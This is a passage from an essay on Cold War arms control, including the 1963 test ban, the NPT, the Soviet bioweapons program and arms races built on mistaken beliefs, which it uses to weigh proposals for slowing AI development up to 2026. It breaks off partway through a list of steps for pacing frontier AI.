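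Late in 1958, scientists and residents of St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure how much strontium-90 children had absorbed. Volunteers gave out forms through schools, churches and dentists, and rewarded donors with a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science" (Mangano, 2011, *Incisors in the heartland*). They had collected over 300,000 teeth by 1970. Children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

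That famous figure came too late to influence the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not lose their baby teeth until around 1970. But in 1963 the survey reported a thirty-fold increase since 1951, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia, and a physician from Washington University presented its findings to the Senate in support of the treaty. President Eisenhower announced a halt to testing in August 1958, before the survey began, so the survey is unlikely to have helped persuade him, although the encyclopedia suggests it did.

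### Three years without tests

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to start one, so Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick, but the offer still put him under pressure to respond. That summer, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. All three nuclear powers hurried through a last round of tests, then began a moratorium that lasted almost three years without a treaty or any inspectors.

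The testing moratorium was between enemies, yet it held about five times as long as the biologists' pause of 1974. Pressure to end it grew on both sides. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended hopes of an agreement at a summit that month. Kennedy's advisers feared that the Soviets were testing secretly underground. By July 1961 Americans favored testing by two to one in a Gallup poll, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. On 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. It exploded 31 bombs in three months, including the largest in history.

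American officials who distrusted the nuclear testing moratorium were right that it would fail, but their distrust did not obviously cause the failure. The United States was still not testing when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave in to his military and resumed tests. He may have expected the Americans to resume soon anyway, in which case each side's pessimism about the other helped end the moratorium. But he also wanted to look strong over Berlin, and he would have wanted that even if he had trusted Kennedy.

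### Why the treaty allowed underground tests

A nuclear explosion in the air releases debris that other countries can collect far away. An underground explosion may leave no sign abroad except a tremor, which is easy to confuse with an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Khrushchev thought they would be spies, and later admitted he had also worried that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to outside observers.

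The two sides spent years arguing about how many inspections to allow. The Americans usually proposed 20 a year, enough to visit a fifth of the tremors on Soviet territory that instruments could not identify. That implies about 100 such tremors. Suppose a country hides secret tests among 100 unidentified tremors, and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random and always recognize a test. Their chance of catching at least one is:

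| Inspections a year | 1 secret test | 5 secret tests | 10 secret tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| **8** | 8% | 35% | 58% |
| **3** | 3% | 14% | 27% |

A single test would probably go undetected even with 20 inspections, but a government that needed a series of tests to develop a new weapon would be taking a serious risk. Intelligence about where to look would make detection more likely, as would fewer earthquakes. With 50 unidentified tremors instead of 100, three inspections would have a 28% chance of catching a country that made five secret tests, twice the chance in the table.

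The US Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes happened in the Soviet Union. In January 1959 the White House announced that new data made underground tests much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. Soviet negotiators called this a diversion and correctly disputed the numbers, but the Air Force office's work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. In the meantime, opponents of a ban used the supposed difficulty of verification to argue against it.

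This is one of the better examples of mistaken pessimism getting in the way of an agreement. The belief was false and affected what the Americans demanded, but it may not have caused the failure of a complete ban. By early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections, while Khrushchev would accept only two or three. Better data might have closed that gap, but the American military chiefs wanted to continue testing for its own sake, and Khrushchev hated the idea of any inspectors.

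Khrushchev also believed that the Americans had already agreed to two to four inspections, and had persuaded his colleagues on that basis. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed. Wittner describes in *Looking Back* how Kennedy sent Cousins to see him in April 1963. After six hours Khrushchev accepted that it had been "an honest misunderstanding". Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a speech proposing an end to the Cold War, and drafted part of it. Kennedy delivered the speech at American University on 10 June, and Khrushchev loved it.

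The negotiators finally settled on a treaty that needed no inspectors. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory, but still allowed underground tests. They finished it in 12 days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August 1963.

After the treaty, testing mostly moved underground. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests were underground, and the great majority of those came after the treaty. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty even helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground testing routine. France and China never signed, and together they exploded more than 70 bombs in the atmosphere, the last in 1980. The three original parties kept their promise anyway. They could test underground, so they had little to gain from resuming atmospheric tests.

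The underground tests stopped much later. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and governments agreed on a complete ban in 1996. By then, instruments could detect most underground tests, so verification was no longer the obstacle it had been. But the US Senate still rejected the ban in 1999, and the treaty is not legally in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most countries have still observed the ban, and North Korea is the only one known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

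### How much the protests mattered

Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives protest most of the credit for nuclear restraint. His best evidence is what officials said. Eisenhower complained that testing was "not evil", but "people have been brought to believe that it is". Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said world opinion was the main reason for the test ban treaty. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, mostly credited two protest groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace.

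Another explanation for the 1963 treaty is that the superpowers could by then destroy each other, and the crises over Berlin and Cuba had frightened them into wanting a more stable relationship. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The nuclear revolution, social dissent, and the evolution of détente*, accept part of this but argue that a nuclear stalemate alone cannot explain the treaty, because the arms race continued. In their account, leaders, allies and dissidents all wanted change at the time, and their shared pressure led to the treaty.

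Leaders also had strategic reasons for wanting a test ban, unrelated to fallout. Kennedy hoped a ban would stop China from getting the bomb, or at least isolate it, and Khrushchev feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. Eisenhower's scientists had told him in 1958 that the United States would soon be ahead in nearly every size of weapon, so a freeze would preserve an American lead.

The treaty's terms suggest that protest made it harder for leaders to keep testing in the open, while strategic interests limited what they gave up. The treaty ended the fallout that had alarmed the public but let the weapons laboratories continue their work, although SANE had wanted all testing to stop. The military chiefs supported it only on condition that underground testing continued. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* notes that public pressure to end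 testing faded once fallout was no longer a major concern. So a partial success may have made a complete ban harder to win.

### Kennedy's forecast and the 1968 treaty

On 21 March 1963 Kennedy said he saw a possibility that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had tested one when he spoke. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

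The forecast could be another of Merton's suicidal prophecies, since Kennedy offered it as a reason to act and governments did act. But it may have been too gloomy from the start. Many countries that could have built a bomb never tried, and some might have decided against it without any treaty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) depended on a deal between the superpowers. The United States had planned a shared nuclear force for its European allies, which the Soviets saw as a step toward a West German bomb. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, explains that between 1964 and 1966 the two governments agreed to leave existing defenses in Europe alone but deny West Germany an independent bomb. McDonnell thinks rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects to gain on the other, when leaders take a long view, and when cheating is hard to hide. Neither superpower had to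 give up any of its own weapons to keep the bomb from other countries.

Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968, and it took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them. They promised not to help others get them, and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Every other country that joined promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return could use nuclear power for peaceful purposes. A country can leave with three months' notice.

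Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check compliance by measuring nuclear material and comparing the amounts with a country's records. Making weapons-usable material is the hardest part of building a bomb, so governments can focus their controls on that step. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, while a weapon usually needs about 90%. Extracting 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the agency's benchmark for one bomb, takes about six tons of natural uranium and a large number of centrifuges. The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel, which also requires specialized plants.

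Inspectors at first checked only what a country declared. India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters then tightened their export controls. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons program that inspectors did not discover until after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors later got wider powers to visit undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept those powers.

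### Did American power do the work?

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argued in 2026 that the NPT is a poor model for AI because American power, not the treaty, limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Its evidence is that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty, and most American allies went without one because they trusted the United States to defend them. Israel built its weapons when it was unsure of American support, and many South Koreans now want a bomb for the same reason.

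The count of four is weaker evidence than it looks, because Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty opened for signature, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. Only North Korea joined, left and then tested a weapon. But this does not prove that the treaty worked, because governments that wanted a bomb had good reason not to sign.

We can learn more from countries that started down the road to a weapon, or already had one, and gave it up:

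| Country | What it gave up | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Sweden** | A research program, in the 1960s | Cost, opposition at home, and generals who preferred other weapons |
| **South Korea** | A secret program, in the 1970s | American threats to withdraw support |
| **Taiwan** | Secret work, in the 1970s and again in 1988 | American pressure |
| **Argentina and Brazil** | Rival programs, by 1991 | Civilian governments, better relations and mutual inspections |
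| **South Africa** | Six finished bombs, around 1990 | Less fear of Soviet-backed forces and the coming end of apartheid |
| **Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan** | Soviet weapons on their territory, by 1996 | Money, diplomatic pressure and security assurances |
| **Libya** | An early program, in 2003 | Sanctions, and fear of attack |

American power best explains nuclear restraint in South Korea and Taiwan, and explains much of it in Ukraine and Libya. It explains much less about Sweden, which was not an American ally, or about Argentina and Brazil, which mainly had to reassure each other. South Africa dismantled its bombs when its leaders no longer thought they needed them. American protection also did not stop Britain and France from building their own weapons as members of NATO.

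Power and agreement worked together. Inspections gave the United States evidence to act on, and a broken promise gave other countries a reason to join sanctions. Without the threat of sanctions or the loss of an ally, a determined government could have ignored the inspectors. Small countries also found it easier to hold back because they could see that their neighbors had promised to do the same, as Argentina and Brazil did.

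The Free Beacon has a stronger case when it doubts that the treaty can be copied for AI. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has proposed an AI equivalent of the NPT, but the Free Beacon argues that Washington cannot offer the necessary guarantees. An American promise of nuclear protection is a substitute for having one's own bombs, and it is not obvious what would substitute for having advanced AI. More fundamentally, the NPT mostly stopped other countries from catching up with the leaders, who had promised to disarm but kept their weapons. The treaty is good evidence that governments can slow the spread of a technology, but it gives little reason to expect the leaders to slow their own development.

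### The Soviet biological weapons program

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in April 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

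Verification would have been difficult even if the Soviets had accepted it. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a country can produce a dangerous quantity in a small building. Western governments signed anyway, partly because they thought the weapons had little military value.

Within about two years the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines, to hide a new weapons program. Its scientists used gene-splicing, then a new technique, to try to make germs resistant to antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later said that about 60,000 people worked on biological weapons at the program's peak, roughly half of them in Biopreparat, and that the program produced smallpox virus by the ton. Outsiders cannot confirm all of his figures, but accounts from other former employees and visits to the sites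 have left no doubt that the program was the largest of its kind in history.

The first public sign came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the day. Most victims had been in a narrow strip running downwind of the laboratory on 2 April, and farm animals had died further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced. President Boris Yeltsin had already acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

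Defectors revealed the wider program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described it in detail. The British and American leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and their experts visited some of the sites in 1991. Alibek defected in 1992. That year Russia promised to end the program and allow visits, but Western inspectors never got into its main military laboratories. Talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would miss cheating and might expose companies' secrets.

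The Soviet breach is the strongest historical support for the view that a rival will cheat. It also shows that a large project can stay secret for a long time, since nobody with detailed knowledge of the program defected until 17 years after the convention was signed. But the United States did not restart its own weapons program, even after it first voiced its suspicions publicly in 1980. It still had its nuclear deterrent, so the Soviet program gave it little reason to build germ weapons. A country that depended on the banned weapon for its safety might have restarted its program.

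Mistrust may have helped keep the Soviet program going. Alibek said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only when he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. If Soviet leaders believed the same, earlier inspections could have reassured them about the Americans as well as exposing the Soviet program. But they may simply have wanted the weapons and used the American threat as an excuse.

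### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia stopped taking part in its inspections and data exchanges in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months while the two held talks.

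Russia had offered to keep observing the limits, but the United States declined because it wanted a better agreement that also covered China. Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. Russia's silence then was partly self-fulfilling pessimism, since talks are less likely if neither side proposes any. But the United States had refused because of which countries an agreement should bind, not because it thought limits were impossible. By late September the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

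The NPT remains in force, but its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a joint statement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) mainly blames the conflict over Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States insisted that the text criticize Iran for breaking its obligations. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under international inspection. After those attacks, a country deciding whether to accept inspectors may reasonably question how much safer inspections would make it.

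On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries have held such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible progress on disarmament. The association wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. As of December, no negotiations had begun.

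## Arms races that began from a mistaken belief about the other side

Ken Alibek wrongly assumed that the Americans were secretly making biological weapons, and Americans made similar mistakes about their rivals. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, the hydrogen bomb because it feared a Soviet one, and more than a thousand long-range missiles after a scare about Soviet missiles that mostly did not exist. In each case we can ask whether the belief was false, whether it changed what people did, and whether their actions made it true.

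### The German bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would make a bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had started a uranium project that spring, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, soon joined it.

By the end of 1942, however, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built the huge factories a bomb required. The Americans were just starting to build theirs, in what became the Manhattan Project.

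British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The British seem to have made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not believe what they did hear. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent the Alsos Mission into Europe to find out for certain. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific leader, later called this evidence "irrefutable", according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

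Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory at Los Alamos to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

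Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the reason they most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no such scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, describes a gradual shift in the government's purpose from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon to use first, against Japan.

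The belief behind the Manhattan Project, that Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb, was not self-fulfilling. It was false from 1942, and although it had changed what the Allies did, it never caused Germany to race. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since a government can't react to a project it doesn't know about. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* that the Allies kept the work secret mainly to hide it from the Germans, though he found little published research on how much the Germans knew.

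The secrecy failed against the Soviet Union because a spy gave Moscow a British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, this report and intelligence about the German project led Stalin to think seriously about resuming nuclear research in 1942. He decided to go ahead even though the German army was advancing into his country and he had little to spare. The Allies' fear of Germany thus helped start a race with the Soviet Union. The physicist Niels Bohr foresaw this danger and discussed it with Rotblat at Los Alamos.

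### The hydrogen bomb

After overestimating the Germans, the Americans underestimated the Soviets, who tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949, almost four years earlier than American intelligence had expected. Edward Teller and several other physicists wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. An atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, would ignite a supply of heavy hydrogen, whose atoms would fuse. Since the hydrogen was cheap and they could keep adding more, the explosion could be as large as they wanted.

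The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present supported one. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join in "a solemn pledge" not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because any country developing a hydrogen bomb would have to test it, and others would probably detect the test.

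The committee recommended developing more atomic bombs for the battlefield. It thought a determined effort to build the Super had a better than even chance of success within five years.

The majority accepted that the Soviets might build the weapon anyway. They answered that an American program would not deter them, and that if the Soviets used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. The committee's own figures help to explain this. It expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. A blast spreads upward as well as outward, so the area it destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy:

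1,000^(2/3) = 100.

About 100 fission bombs could destroy as large an area as the largest hydrogen bomb (the "Super") the committee considered. The United States had about 170 fission bombs at the end of 1949.

President Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950. By the usual account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and decided within minutes. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that neither government asked the other whether there was an alternative, and suggests they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control.

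### Would Stalin have held back?

Andrei Sakharov, who supplied key ideas for the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought the opportunity never existed. He dismissed the kind of agreement that Fermi and Rabi wanted in his memoirs, according to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that the Soviets would have seen any American renunciation as "a clever feint" or a sign of stupidity, and would have taken advantage of it either way.

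Sakharov was a young physicist in 1950 and took no part in Stalin's decisions, so his view is an informed guess, but the history mostly supports it. By June 1948, a year and a half before Truman's decision, the Soviet government had a team studying the hydrogen bomb, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. In July 1950 Soviet weapons scientists considered a very powerful atomic bomb that would have been fully competitive with their first hydrogen design, but concluded that it could not replace the hydrogen bomb, partly because hydrogen promised almost unlimited energy. It is therefore hard to believe that Stalin would have settled for atomic bombs if Truman had.

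In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who ran an American weapons laboratory in the 1950s, makes a case for restraint that does not depend on Stalin's goodwill. He supposes that the United States gave up the hydrogen bomb but kept improving its atomic bombs, and that the Soviets ignored this restraint. In August 1953 the Soviets would still have tested the bomb they actually tested, which had a yield of a few hundred kilotons and got part of its energy from fusion. The United States would already have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb. It would then have started a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, with much better computers than it had in 1950.

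York compares what happened with two alternatives, using "superbomb" for a weapon in which a small atomic explosion sets off a very large fusion explosion:

| First test of a superbomb | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | November 1952 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 |
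| **Soviet Union** | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the two countries would have tested superbombs within months of each other. It takes years to turn a prototype into an arsenal, so York thought a few months would have made no difference. In the best case, the superbomb would not have arrived until Eisenhower and Khrushchev had replaced Truman and Stalin, and the new leaders were more interested in arms control. York put the chance that this would have led to an agreement at much less than even, but thought the benefit would have been great enough to justify a small risk.

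York thought the Soviets would have taken longer without the American tests, which showed their scientists that a better design existed. Soviet records published later partly support him. *The Race Accelerates*, a history by the Russian weapons physicist Goncharov, describes how Soviet theorists sketched a two-stage bomb in January 1954 but doubted that it would work. On 1 March the Americans exploded the bomb that contaminated the *Lucky Dragon*. Reports of its power convinced the Soviets that a workable design existed, and they found the crucial idea in March and April. But they had begun looking for a two-stage design before the first American superbomb test, so they might have found one later on their own.

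Goncharov also shows that Moscow reacted quickly to Truman's decision. Within four days, a Soviet committee had discussed how to advance the hydrogen bomb, and by 26 February the government had ordered work on a one-megaton design. After the American test of November 1952, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, told his scientists to "marshal every effort".

The race for the hydrogen bomb probably did not begin from a mistaken belief, since the Americans were right that the Soviets would build one. American work made the Soviets build it faster, but they had already started. Of these cases, this one best supports the claim that rivals won't stop. If York is right, Truman's mistake was to assume that the United States therefore had to build the bomb first. Sakharov's argument is a strong objection to a pledge with Stalin but a weak one to York's argument, which already assumes that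 the Soviets would have gone ahead.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviets could have 500 of these missiles by about 1962. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

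The Soviets had deployed only a few intercontinental missiles, because their first model was enormous and awkward to fuel. American U-2 spy planes had photographed too little of the country to prove this, but from August 1960 satellites covered much more of it. In June 1961 American intelligence still thought the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, and in September it reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

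The American build-up continued anyway. Kennedy had sped up the Minuteman and missile submarine programs early in 1961, before the September estimate, but his government settled on 1,000 Minutemen well after it. The Air Force had wanted up to 3,000. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said in a speech that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By then he blamed uncertainty about what the Soviets might build, rather than a mistake about what they already had.

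The Soviet Union later built the force the Americans had imagined. In 1962 it was so far behind that Khrushchev tried to make up some of the difference by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy made him remove them. Afterwards, a Soviet diplomat told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Around 1970 the Soviets overtook the Americans in land-based intercontinental missiles.

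The missile gap passes the test only in part, but it comes closest of the three cases. The belief was false, it helped start the American build-up, and American superiority gave the Soviets a strong reason to build hundreds of missiles of their own. However, the Soviet military wanted more missiles anyway, and Kennedy's government kept building after it learned the truth.

The Strasbourg documents of 1944 and the satellite photographs of 1961 both came close to the test Biggs proposed, because they changed little except what officials believed about their rival. Both times, officials learned that the rival was far behind and carried on. Fear of the rival may have been needed to start these programs, but by then they could continue without it. Generals wanted the weapons, politicians had promised them, and scientists wanted to see whether they would work. Correcting a false belief is therefore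 much more likely to prevent a race if it happens before the other side's supposed progress has been used to justify a large program.

### What people think others would do

Governments in these cases were guessing about secretive enemies. A very large survey about climate change found that people also misjudge their own neighbors.

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Each country's sample represented its population aged 15 and over. The interviewers also asked respondents to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would do the same, whether people in their country should try to fight global warming, and whether their government should do more.

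| | Share of people |
|---|---|
| **Would give 1% of their income** | 69% |
| **Average guess of how many others would** | 43% |
| **Think people in their country should try to fight global warming** | 86% |
| **Want their government to do more** | 89% |

The average guess was too low in all 125 countries. Part of the gap might come from people who had no idea and chose a number near 50, which would be too low wherever most people were willing. But in 11 countries no more than half of people were willing, and the average guess was still too low.

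People who expected more of others were also more willing to give. Each additional percentage point in someone's guess went with a 0.46-point increase in that person's own likelihood of saying yes. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the whole 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points (26 × 0.46). But willingness could also affect the guess, since people often assume that others are like themselves.

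It is also easy to say yes to an interviewer. In a separate American sample, people who said they would give 1% donated 43% more to a climate charity than the rest, so the answer is some evidence of willingness to give. Still, some of those who guessed low may have been thinking about what their neighbors would actually pay, and they may have been right about that.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey on AI. Polls have often found that most Americans would prefer slower AI development, but to measure a misperception, pollsters would also have to ask the same people what they think others want. Asking engineers and executives at AI companies would be even more useful, because they might each be willing to slow down but think their colleagues would not. The climate results make such a mistake about AI plausible, but they don't show that it exists. They are also weak evidence about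 governments, since an American president who knew that most Chinese people wanted slower AI would still not know what China's leaders would do.

### Does talk of a race with China create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2025 that talk of a race between the United States and China toward superhuman AI helps create one. He thought there was little evidence that the Chinese government was making an all-out effort to build it. China's policies put more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy. Americans who believe in the race have a reason to oppose safety rules, build faster and deny China advanced chips. Chinese leaders can then take these actions as proof that they are in a contest they must not lose. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, likewise treats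 the story that AI is inevitable as part of the problem.

The best reply is that talk of an AI race describes a competition that already exists. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, years before most of the American talk about racing to AGI. AI is valuable to armies and companies regardless of how people describe the competition. Governments also cannot always wait for proof of what a rival is doing. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program for many years and built an atomic bomb much sooner than American intelligence expected. If coming second would be a disaster, it may be right to act on a modest probability that a rival is racing, as the physicists did in 1939.

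This reply gives the United States a good reason not to assume that China is holding back, and a reason to spend more on finding out what China is doing, which would have helped in both 1942 and 1958. The 2017 plan shows that China wanted a leading AI industry, but a country can want that without racing toward AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore makes a fairly good case that the belief was false, at least when he wrote, and that it changed what Americans did, since politicians and companies have often cited China as a reason to move faster.

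The weak point in this argument is its last step, the claim that American behavior made China race. Chinese companies had a strong reason to build better models as soon as American ones became popular and profitable, even if nobody in Washington had ever mentioned a race. American chip restrictions gave China another reason to make its own chips, but it had been trying to do that since well before the restrictions. China's response to a serious offer to slow down together could help separate the effect of talk about a race from these other motives. Neither Truman nor Stalin made such an offer about the hydrogen bomb, which is one reason people still argue about how the other side would have responded.

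## AI from the 2023 pause letter to the slowdown proposals of 2026

In March 2023, long before anyone asked China whether it would slow down, American AI companies had a chance to find out whether their own competitors would. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, who would use the time to agree on safety rules. If the companies did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. A footnote listed human cloning, inherited gene edits, gain-of-function research and eugenics as things that society had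 already paused.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, but no company paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, who had organized it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He said their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

Tegmark's pessimism did not keep him from asking for a pause, so it can't explain why the pause didn't happen. Pessimism among the executives might explain it, but they may not have wanted to pause anyway. Amodei later wrote that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people much, and nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. An executive who thought this in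 2023 would have refused to pause even if every rival had promised to stop. Unlike the biologists of 1974, most of the letter's signers also did not run the laboratories that would have had to stop.

The letter had more effect on politics. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and notes that the White House soon got companies to make voluntary safety commitments. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, thought those commitments were far too weak. He also pointed out that China already required approval for products such as chatbots, which showed that a government could slow the release of AI if it wanted to. Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded the AI company Inflection, thought the people who wrote the letter had damaged their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

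### How Amodei's position changed

At the start of 2026, Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple for a halt to work, and that if companies in democratic countries held back, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, because the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement.

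By June Amodei was asking for more government control. He wrote that the measures he had supported until then were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". He thought the evidence of AI's risks had since become undeniable, especially after his company found that its model Claude Mythos Preview posed serious dangers to cybersecurity.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which said that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. They would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. He proposed three steps:

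1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
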